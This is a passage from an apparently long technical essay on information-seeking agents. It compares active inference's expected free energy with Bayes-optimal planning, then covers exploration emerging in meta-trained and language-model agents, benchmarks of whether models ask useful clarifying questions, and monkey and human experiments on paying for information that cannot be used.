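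The practical case for the new formulation is stronger, because it allows standard inference methods, whereas earlier programs had to list every plan or search a tree of plans. Nuijten and colleagues tested it on a T-maze, a maze where actions have random effects, and a grid world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The epistemic priors were enough to make the agents seek information. In the random maze, agents that chose later actions based on the state did better than agents that fixed a sequence in advance.

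*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to agents that learn several sets of parameters at once, and adds a correction for the entropy of the agent's actions. Without the correction, the agent could lower its variational free energy just by acting more randomly. The planning objective is therefore variational free energy plus this correction, even with the epistemic priors.

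Other proponents assume from the start that agents favour low expected free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) obtains planning by giving the agent a prior over paths that favours low expected free energy. Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, quote the 2015 paper as resting on "the premise that agents minimise the expected free energy". Such a premise can still be useful, but its merits then depend on how well the resulting agents choose.

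### Comparing expected free energy with Bayes-optimal planning

Some writers call the epistemic term the value of information. Wei tests this by comparing three planners that collect the same rewards. The Bayes-optimal planner is closed-loop, the naive planner is open-loop, and the standard active inference planner is open-loop with expected information gain added to its reward. All three update their beliefs when observations arrive.

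Wei proves that the amount an open-loop planner misses at each step is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2I}$$

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest absolute reward and *I* is the information gain in nats. Adding information gain to the reward might therefore make up for some of what the planner misses. Wei's main theorem limits each planner's total loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy:

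$$L_{\text{naive}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}\,\bar I}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$$L_{\text{active}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}\,\bar I}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{(C+1)\,\bar I}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *Ī* is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, ε measures how much the naive planner's estimates disagree with the Bayes-optimal policy's choices, and *C* bounds how much more often either planner reaches a situation than the Bayes-optimal policy does.

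Active inference has a lower limit on its loss, but this doesn't prove that its loss is lower. Both planners could lose much less than their limits, and the naive planner could lose less than active inference. The proof also assumes that active inference is no worse than naive planning as measured by ε, which is part of what we want to find out.

Another assumption is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. The proof needs this because √(2*I*) is no larger than *I* only when *I* is at least 2. An agent distinguishing between two equally likely states can learn at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two doors or the T-maze. The state must have at least eight possible values, since ln 7 = 1.95 and ln 8 = 2.08. It must also keep changing unpredictably, because an agent could learn 2.08 nats about a fixed state with eight possible values only once.

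Where the assumptions hold, the limits are usually too high to be informative. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 20 in total. *C* is at least 1 because it limits a ratio of two probability distributions, and *Ī* is at least 2 by assumption, so even with ε = 0 the limits are at least 360 for naive planning and 320 for active inference. Wei describes the limits as conservative and notes that in many real problems uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the three planners behave much alike.

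Wei also shows that information gain, unlike the value function of a Bayes-optimal agent, is concave in the belief. The reward for learning is therefore greatest when the agent has most to learn, which can distract it from the task. Wei contrasts information gain with a reward for being certain, which is convex and which some designers use in robots that explore an area.

### The price of a nat

Maisto and colleagues write that expected free energy "automatically entails the appropriate level of exploration". The level depends, however, on how strongly the designer states the agent's preferences. Suppose that the log preference for an outcome is λ times its reward, plus a constant. Dividing by λ, we can write what the agent maximises at each step as

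$$\text{expected reward} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{information gain}$$

One nat is therefore worth 1/λ in reward. Seeing the coin under the cup provides 0.693 nats, so the agent will give up to 0.693/λ in reward to see it. This is 0.69 at λ = 1, more than the 0.6 from the safe exit, and 0.07 at λ = 10.

The same exchange rate affects the choice between the doors and the exit, because opening a door reveals where the prize is. At λ = 1, opening a door at random scores 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193, while the exit scores 0.6. The agent chooses a door whenever λ is below 6.93. This choice lowers its expected reward by 0.1 in exchange for information it can no longer use.

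The next table shows the most reward each kind of agent would give up for a look. "Standard" is open-loop expected free energy. "Sophisticated" is the closed-loop version Friston and colleagues published in 2021, which evaluates each later step from the belief the agent will hold by then. Every plan has the same number of steps, so the constant cancels.

| Observation | Bayes-optimal | Standard, λ = 1 | Standard, λ = 10 | Sophisticated, λ = 1 | Sophisticated, λ = 10 |
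|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, *q* = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.019 | 0.3 | 0.269 |
| Perfect sign | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.5 | 0.469 |
| Coin | 0 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.693 | 0.069 |

The standard agent would pay as much for the coin as for the perfect sign, and no value of λ fixes this. At λ = 1.73 the agent would pay up to 0.4 for the perfect sign, which is the correct amount, but it would pay the same for the coin. Raising λ further makes it pay less for the coin but also makes it reject signs that are worth buying. At λ = 10, for example, it would refuse to pay 0.1 for a perfect sign.

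### Counting information twice

The sophisticated agent expects to use what it learns, so its expected reward already includes the whole value of the sign. Wei points out that the pragmatic part of its objective is the same as a Bayes-optimal agent's, and that adding the information term makes the two objectives differ. At λ = 10, the agent counts the 0.4 of extra reward from the perfect sign, then adds 0.069 for the information that produced it. If seeing the sign reduced its reward by 0.45, the agent would still choose to see it and end up with 0.55, although it could have had 0.6 by leaving.

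At λ = 1 the distortion is worse. Offered one free look, the sophisticated agent chooses the coin over the perfect sign. It will open a door either way and learn where the prize is, so the sign adds nothing to the total it expects to learn, while the coin adds 0.693 nats. After looking at the coin, the agent opens a door at random and expects a reward of 0.5, when the sign would have guaranteed 1. It makes this mistake whenever λ is below about 1.39.

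Open-loop planning leaves out the reward an agent can gain by using future observations to choose its actions. An information bonus can roughly approximate that reward. Closed-loop planning already includes it, so adding an information term makes sense only if someone wants the agent to learn things that won't improve its rewards.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues examine the zero-temperature limit, in which λ goes to infinity. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers the state exactly. Under those conditions, the standard scheme maximises reward when one decision remains, but not in general when more remain. The sophisticated scheme maximises reward for any finite number of decisions, because it then coincides with backward induction.

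The standard scheme fails because it scores each possible next action by adding up the weights of all the plans that begin with that action, including plans the agent would abandon after seeing what happened. Backward induction counts only the later actions that the agent would take.

In this limit, a nat of information is worth no reward, so the information term can only break ties. Among plans with the same expected reward, the agent picks one that keeps the most future states open and has the clearest observations. It would look at the coin only if looking didn't reduce its expected reward. The theorem therefore covers only the case in which the agent never trades reward for information. Da Costa and colleagues add that the published version of the sophisticated scheme doesn't generally infer the state exactly, so the reward it collects in practice depends on how good its approximations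 are.

They also question whether maximising reward is the right standard. People explore and keep their options open even in tasks that reward them for doing something else, although exploring often increases later reward. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* accordingly describes behaviour under expected free energy as Bayes-optimal in two senses, one from decision theory and one from the design of informative experiments. Accepting both aims still leaves open how much reward a nat of information is worth, which the designer decides by setting λ.

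## How trained agents come to seek information

An active inference agent looks at the sign partly because its designer included the value of information in its objective. Training on reward alone can produce the same behaviour, but only if the training can connect reading the sign to the later reward.

### How credit reaches the sign

Suppose looking at the sign with *q* = 0.8 lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, and the agent can't see the sign from the doors. At first it doesn't know what the sign means. It plays many rounds, with the prize placed at random each time, and learns only from its rewards.

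An agent with memory arrives at the doors remembering which way the sign pointed. It tries different actions and averages the rewards that follow each one. Opening the door that the sign pointed to averages 0.8, opening the other door averages 0.2, and the exit gives 0.6. Being at the doors with the sign in memory is therefore worth 0.8, the highest of the three. Q-learning values each action at its own reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Looking has a reward of −0.05, so its value is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. This is more than the 0.6 from leaving at once, so the agent learns to look.

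An agent without memory gets the same input at the doors whichever way the sign pointed, so it can't learn to respond differently to the two readings. Its best option after looking is to take the exit. That makes looking worth 0.55, so the agent learns in training not to look.

The agent has to learn to follow the sign before it can learn that looking at it is worthwhile. Some training methods credit looking with the reward that follows. Under these methods, an agent that always opens a door after looking must follow the sign more than three times in four before looking earns more on average than leaving. Until then, training discourages looking, and an agent that stops looking too early never learns to use the sign. Designers usually address this by making the agent take some random actions during training.

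The agent must also be able to act on what it learns. If the right-hand door were jammed, the sign would be worth 0.1 instead of 0.2, before subtracting the penalty for reading it, because the agent could act on the sign only when it pointed left. If both doors were jammed, the sign would be worth nothing.

Finally, credit for the reward has to reach back to the act of looking. If the door is *k* steps from the sign, looking is worth 0.8γ*ᵏ* − 0.05. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.67 at one step but 0.598 at two. An agent trained with this discount factor would therefore ignore a sign two steps from the doors, even though looking would increase its undiscounted reward.

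### Learning to explore across rounds

If the prize stays in the same place for several rounds, the agent can learn where it is without a sign. Opening a random door gives 0.5 in the first round and reveals the prize's location, so the agent can get 1 in the second. The total of 1.5 is more than the 1.2 from leaving twice, but leaving is better if there is only one round.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one policy with memory on many tasks like this. In 2016, groups led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang independently developed an approach known as RL². They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, whose internal state acts as a memory, and gave it a record of its past actions, observations and rewards. The network learned to explore without a bonus, and once trained, it could adapt to a new task without changing its weights.

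*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik et al., 2020) compared networks of this kind with exact Bayes-optimal agents on small prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved almost identically, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal computation. This agrees with the theory, because the policy that earns the most reward on average over a set of tasks is the Bayes-optimal policy for an agent whose prior matches that set. The training tasks therefore act as the prior, so an agent trained only where signs were useless would learn to ignore them.

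### A language model trained on reward alone

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) set out three conditions under which they expected exploration to emerge from reward alone. Tasks must repeat, so that early discoveries stay useful; the agent's memory must span several episodes; and training must credit early choices with later rewards. They then removed each condition in turn.

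They started with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model already trained on text, and trained a small set of additional weights so that the model estimated the value of each action. Its input was its most recent actions, observations and rewards. In one test, it chose between three arms that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. In the other, it had to avoid holes and reach a goal in a gridworld based on the game Frozen Lake, and reaching the goal in *t* steps gave a reward of 1/*t*. The task changed with probability 1/*n* after each episode, so each task lasted *n* episodes on average.

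The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent that already knows the task gets 1. An agent following the ε-greedy rule usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes takes a random one.

| Average episodes per task | Bandit, ε-greedy | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, trained model | Gridworld, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
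| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With long tasks, the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval was ±0.055, so its lead over Thompson sampling is unlikely to be due to chance. Rentschler and Roberts expected this lead, because Thompson sampling is designed for good performance in the long run.

The next table shows the effect of memory, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes). Tasks lasted 30 episodes on average.

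| Memory (tokens) | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | – |

The bandit score collapsed only at 32 tokens and was highest at 256, not 1,024. The agent needed more memory in the gridworld because episodes there are longer.

Without the third condition, training gave no credit across episodes. An arm's estimated value was then just its expected reward on the next pull, so the agent had no incentive to give up reward for information. Yet Rentschler and Roberts report no appreciable loss in the bandit, although they don't give the score. In the gridworld, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408.

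The researchers suggest that the model was doing something close to Thompson sampling. Its estimates of each action's value could vary with irrelevant details of its long input. If they varied more when the evidence was weak, taking the action with the highest estimate would resemble sampling from a belief. When the researchers ran the model on the same arms with different random histories, its choices varied at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They acknowledge that this mechanism has no theoretical proof, and it seems to work less well when rewards are several steps away, as in the gridworld.

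### Inferring exploration from reward

Rentschler and Roberts infer exploration mainly from reward, which makes two of their tests hard to interpret. In the bandit task, each episode is a single pull. If every pull brings a new set of arms, no strategy can beat random choice, so even a perfect explorer would score 0. An agent that immediately forgets its results would also score about 0, whether or not it tried unfamiliar arms. The low scores confirm that exploration is useless without repetition or memory, but they can't show that the model stopped exploring.

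The bandit result without credit across episodes may have a simpler explanation than Thompson sampling. If all three arms have a uniform prior, an agent that maximizes only the next reward will still gather information by accident. It switches arms after a failure on its first pull because that arm's expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.33. In the earlier example, where a familiar arm gives a reward with probability 0.6, the same agent would never try the new arm. Adding a familiar arm to the experiment would help to separate the two explanations.

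The researchers also trained the model only on data from random actions, so it never had to learn on its own that an informative action was worth trying. Before each test, they filled its memory with more random play. The variation in its early choices came from differences in this random play and may not have reflected its uncertainty about the arms.

Some more direct evidence comes from records of where the agent spent its time during ten trials in one gridworld. In the first three episodes, it spent 85 per cent of its time on the starting square and one neighbouring square, and 9 per cent in holes. From the eighth episode onwards, it spent 73 per cent of its time on those two squares and 0.2 per cent in holes, and it spent more time on squares further away. But in some trials the agent never reached the goal, and in others it found the goal by luck and then stopped exploring. In the worst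 cases, it kept walking into walls.

### Credit across several attempts

When designers train a language-model agent to complete tasks, they usually reward each attempt separately. An attempt that fails but reveals how to succeed next time then gets no credit. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this for Qwen3-4B, another small model. Their agent had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a note about what went wrong after each failure. The total credited to attempt *n* was

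$$G_n = g_n + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_m$$

where *g* is the reward within one attempt. They usually set γ to 0.6, so a failed attempt that made the next one succeed would earn 60 per cent of the reward for success.

The table compares the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by this method and by the strongest ordinary training method tested.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
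|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Credit across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Credit across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping | Credit across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and online shopping, the agent did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect if it were giving up early reward to learn. In Sokoban, the player can see the whole puzzle, so the improvement there probably came from learning from mistakes rather than from uncovering hidden facts.

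Jiang and colleagues measure exploration by how much the agent's attempts vary, but varied attempts aren't necessarily useful exploration. The model's attempts varied most before any of this training, when it solved only 6.8 per cent of Sokoban puzzles on the first attempt. The agent's success also depended on what it kept in memory. In Minesweeper, it solved 80.5 per cent of tasks with only its notes, 69.5 per cent with only a record of its moves, and 74.4 per cent with both.

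*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues report average relative improvements of 9.2 to 19.3 per cent over earlier methods. In one variant, early attempts earned credit only for improving later answers. This helped on a dataset that required repeated searches.

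Training of this kind doesn't always favour exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compared reinforcement learning on bandits with imitation of expert play. Reinforcement learning transferred better to unfamiliar bandits, but the study also reports that a bias towards exploitation emerged.

### Whether agents ask about what matters

Early studies found that language models explored poorly when given a bandit problem in a prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported in 2024 that robust exploration was rare. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), work in 2025 found that reasoning models behaved more like people on simple bandits but still struggled to direct their exploration in complex environments. More recent studies use practical tasks, in which the agent can ask a person, search or run a test.

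Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured whether agents ask for the facts that would change their decisions. In each of 43 planning tasks, such as assigning passengers to vehicles, a simulated operator knew several facts that were missing from the agent's records. The loss ℓ of a plan is 0 if the plan is optimal and 1 if it can't be carried out. The value of asking about a fact is the regret

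$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{without the fact}),\; \ell(x;\text{with the fact})\}$$

where *x* ranges over possible plans. This is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. Like the value of perfect information, it is zero if one plan is best either way, but it uses the worst case instead of an average.

The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows, as with the two folded slips of paper. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. Not knowing this leads to a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides leads to a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second.

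Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with "twins" that sound just as important but make no difference to the best plan. For example, one twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best whether or not it does. The important fact in this pair is about vehicle 1, so an agent that reasons well about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 more often than about vehicle 2.

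| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told every fact | Loss when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.029 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.058 | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.258 | 0.819 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.173 | 0.979 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on most of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there but learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered. The agents had a solver, so they could have calculated which answers would change their plans.

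These results are preliminary and come from one run per task. The operator also refused general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real colleague would probably answer, so the losses may be too high. The refusals don't explain why the agents asked about the twins almost as often as about the facts that mattered.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in programming and database work. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that only a simulated person could resolve. The models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three tries when given all the information, but only 5 to 39 per cent when they had to ask for it. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–9 per cent.

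The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14 per cent of the gaps, although more than half its questions were relevant. Gemini resolved 59 per cent, but only 36 per cent of its questions were relevant. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes models that similarly notice when a question is ambiguous but do not ask for clarification. They were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents.

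We would expect this if training rarely rewarded questions. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks either provide complete instructions or reward a lucky guess as much as a careful question. Neither study tested whether the models' training caused the problem.

### Whether agents take the cost into account

An agent should stop seeking information when the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and three boxes, one of which holds a prize. Each check of a box multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. The agent matched the reference policy in 23 per cent of cases when it didn't know each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94 per cent when the prompt stated the probabilities. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, it matched the policy in only 20 per cent of cases, even when given the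 probabilities. As in the tiger puzzle, explicit probabilities helped, but the agent also had to reason about them.

The reference policy guesses when one box has a probability above γ and otherwise checks the likeliest box. With three boxes this isn't always optimal, although Ding and colleagues say it is. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ = 0.55, guessing at once is worth 0.5, while checking first is worth at most 0.44. The 94 per cent therefore measures agreement with a sensible but sometimes suboptimal rule.

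In a second experiment, the agent had to read a data file of unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked, and the relative penalties for these two actions varied. Before training on the task, the agent always ran a test before trying its code, even when trying the code carried the smaller penalty. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the agent still tested first. When Ding and colleagues also gave it estimated probabilities for each format during training, its choices varied with the penalties, and the average reward rose slightly further, to 0.268.

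Agents with a search engine can also search too much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made about 70 per cent more searches than they needed. This figure counts any search made after an agent has the right answer as unnecessary. Because an agent can't always tell when its answer is right, some of those searches may have been reasonable checks. But accuracy also peaked at around seven searches and then declined. An ideal agent wouldn't expect more evidence to make its answers worse, so the models were probably misreading or misusing some of what they found.

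### Changing how agents seek information

Some methods improve an agent's choices without further training. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) prompted two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0, to test their assumptions before planning. When a robot arm had a hidden fault, Gemini succeeded 80 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 6 per cent with the best earlier method. GPT-4o's success rate rose only from 12 to 22 per cent, and on one block-stacking task it did worse with this method than with the best alternative.

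Other researchers calculate the value of a question explicitly. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare the expected benefit of asking with the burden on the user. This did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules across games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) used a version of Battleship in which players can ask questions. Many language models asked less informative questions than people did, and the researchers' methods raised the expected information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question.

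Designers can also train agents with a reward for good questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their method rewards a question by

$$\ln P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{with the user's reply}) - \ln P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{without it})$$

where a fixed reference model supplies both probabilities. A reply that doubles the probability of the right answer earns 0.69, while one about an irrelevant coin earns nothing. If the reference model's probabilities are accurate, the average reward equals the expected information gain about the answer. A second reward depends on whether the query was actually ambiguous, which teaches the agent when to ask.

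Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train Qwen3 32B. The agent received 0.3 for each question that addressed one of the gaps and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions on new tasks and solved more of those tasks. Training on database work also improved its programming, and training on programming improved its database work.

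This method rewards the agent for finding information, whereas the method of Jiang and colleagues rewards only success. In a task with four gaps, the agent receives 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 for finding one, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new gap. That threshold depends on numbers the designer chose, not on how much the answer would improve the result. This does little harm in these tasks because the agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If the list of gaps also included facts like the twins, the agent would receive just as much reward for asking about them.

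## Wanting information for its use and wanting it for itself

An agent that wants only the prize and an agent that gets a reward for every bit it learns will both walk up to the sign. Once the information has no use, an agent that values it only as a means should give up nothing to get it, while an agent for which it has final value should still give something up.

### Three tests at the doors

The most direct test is to make the information irrelevant to every later choice. Suppose both doors are locked, the agent knows this, and all it can do is take the exit for 0.6. A sign with *q* = 0.8 still provides 0.278 bits about where the prize is, but the prize's location no longer affects the agent's reward. An agent that maximises reward will refuse to look at the sign if looking reduces its reward. It has no reason to refuse if looking leaves its reward unchanged, so the test is much stronger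 when looking reduces reward.

Another test compares how much reward the agent will give up for information with how much that information is worth. With the doors unlocked, the sign provides 0.278 bits whether the exit gives a reward of 0.6 or 0.9, but it is worth 0.2 in the first case and nothing in the second. An agent that still gives up reward for the sign in the second case either wants something besides the prize or has miscalculated.

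We can also let the agent become certain of where the prize is. The sign then gives it no information, so even an agent that wants information for its own sake should lose interest. An agent that reads signs out of habit will still read it.

The agent in the last section that gave up 0.05 to look came to assign a value of 0.75 to looking, compared with 0.6 for leaving. Suppose it acts on these stored values, and after each look it moves the value of looking a tenth of the way towards the reward it received that round. With the doors locked, looking and then leaving gives a reward of 0.55, so the agent stops looking after 14 looks, when the stored value first falls below 0.6. If looking is free, the reward is 0.6 each round, so the stored value never falls below 0.6 and the agent never stops looking.

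The table shows what each agent does when the doors are locked, assuming the prize moves at random between rounds and the agent rewarded for information gets 1 per bit.

| Agent | Free look | Look costs 0.05 | Look costs 0.05, prize's location known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | Indifferent | Leaves | Leaves |
| Gets a reward for information gain | Looks | Looks | Leaves |
| Has a learned habit | Looks | Looks 14 times, then leaves | Looks 14 times, then leaves |

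These predictions assume that the agent believes the doors are locked. If a reward maximiser thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that they are open, the sign is worth more than 0.05 to it, so it will give up 0.05 to look. Experimenters can tell people that information is useless, but an animal has to learn this from experience.

### News that monkeys cannot use

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two rhesus macaques faced a choice like the one at the locked doors. On each trial, the monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, then waited a few seconds for a large or small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One colour was followed by a symbol that showed which size was coming, and the other by a random symbol. Within a few days,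 one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other monkey was choosing it nearly always.

Advance news might have helped the monkeys prepare to drink, so in a second experiment an informative symbol appeared before the water on every trial. The monkeys could choose only whether to see one sooner, and both preferred to. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative colour.

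The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that they presumed to release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. These neurons fired more when a symbol announced a large drink, and many also fired more at the target that promised information. The monkey with the stronger preference for information had the stronger neural response to that target. In the other monkey, the response was stronger in sessions when the monkey chose information more often. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the brain learns to seek information through the same system by which it learns to seek water. Recordings from two animals can't show that the neurons caused the preference, and the monkeys gave up nothing to get the information.

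Some other animals give up food for information they cannot use. In *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review experiments in which pigeons and starlings chose the informative option even when it yielded a fifth as much food. Rats also preferred the informative option, but not when it meant giving up a lot of food. Goldfish showed no preference, although they had learned how the task worked.

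### What people will pay

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, offered 80 people early news of a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal odds. During the wait, five cards turned over one at a time. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win, and in the other the colours were unrelated to the outcome. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only from winnings, so the highest price reduced the expected reward from 10 cents to 7.5. The 40 people in the first experiment chose the informative cards on 44 per cent of trials and gave up 2.9 per cent of their available winnings. They bought less as the price rose. Their interest did not fade significantly over seven blocks of trials, although we might expect a habit that kept losing money to fade.

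People will also accept pain to get information. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) let 40 people find out how much they had won on a coin flip if they first accepted a burst of heat on the forearm. They kept the winnings either way. They accepted even the most painful heat, which averaged 45.8°C, nearly half the time. They accepted pain more often when the two possible amounts were further apart and when the average amount was higher. A fair coin flip provides one bit of information whatever the stakes, so the number of bits can't explain this pattern.

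*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 565 people chose between lotteries, some of which came with early news of the result. On average, people would pay 1.00 cents for the news, which was 17 per cent of a typical lottery's expected reward. They would pay 1.06 cents when the result was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was already certain, so they still paid about two thirds as much when there was nothing left to learn about the amount. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted an extra visual cue or confirmation that the money would arrive. Only the difference of 0.34 cents is good evidence that people were paying to reduce uncertainty.

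Four monkeys in a similar task, with juice as the reward, also gave up more for news of uncertain results. The researchers passed a weak current through the lateral habenula, a small brain region where many neurons tracked the combined value of juice and information, and this changed the monkeys' choices.

### News that people would rather not have

A reward maximiser that meets the premises of Good's theorem would never give up reward to avoid free information, and neither would an agent that is rewarded for information gain. People often avoid such information. Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, cite a survey in which about half of the respondents did not want to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to cancer. This information might have been useful to them, since it could affect medical decisions.

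Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, propose that people consider how information will affect their actions, feelings and thinking. Each effect can count for or against finding out. Kelly and Sharot tested this proposal in five studies with 543 people. In the first, 80 participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence, and said how much they wanted to see each rating. They wanted to see a rating more when they thought it would be useful, when they expected to feel better for knowing it, and when they often thought about the trait. The three motives had effects of similar size overall, but feelings were the dominant motive for 27.5 per cent of participants, thinking for 26.25 per cent and usefulness for 20 per cent, while the rest had no dominant motive. Participants only imagined the ratings and did not have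 to pay to see them.

If someone enjoys a belief in proportion to the probability of a good outcome, they should not expect news to change how they feel on average, because the average of their possible new beliefs equals their present one. Golman et al., in *Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, assume that news also draws attention to the belief, so knowing something affects a person's feelings more than suspecting it. People would then seek news about matters they like thinking about and avoid news about matters they don't.

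### Paying for pleasant anticipation

If feelings matter this much, the buyers in these experiments may have wanted the pleasure of looking forward to a win and not the information itself. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, developed this idea into a model. Anticipation alone isn't enough, because an even chance of a prize gives half as much to look forward to as a certain prize, and early news makes the prize certain half the time. They therefore assume that surprise makes anticipation stronger. Its weight is

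$$\eta = \eta_0 + c\,|\delta|$$

where δ is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what the news tells it to expect.

Let *A* be the unweighted pleasure of waiting for a certain prize worth 1. Without news, an even chance of the prize gives 0.5η₀*A*. Good news raises the expected prize by 0.5, so if we count only the prize in the prediction error, early news gives 0.5(η₀ + 0.5*c*)*A*. The news is worth the difference, 0.25*cA*, even though the agent cannot act on it. Bad news can have the opposite effect by increasing dread.

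A longer wait leaves more time for anticipation, at least up to a point. Iigaya and colleagues tested this with two groups of men (14 and 31), using erotic pictures as the reward because people can enjoy them immediately. Both groups were indifferent to early news when the wait was 10 seconds or less and preferred it when the wait was 20 or 40 seconds. The news provides one bit however long the wait is, so a fixed reward per bit would not produce this result. But Bennett and colleagues propose that people dislike being uncertain for a long time, which would also make them care more about news during a long wait. Brain recordings haven't settled which explanation is right. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports data consistent with both.

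An agent that wants to reduce uncertainty should want bad news as well as good, so tests with bad news could help show whether an animal wants information for itself. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons don't seem motivated by a signal that clearly announces only bad outcomes, which suggests that they seek the signal that announces food. Rats prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal announces food, so the appeal of such a signal can't be their only motive.

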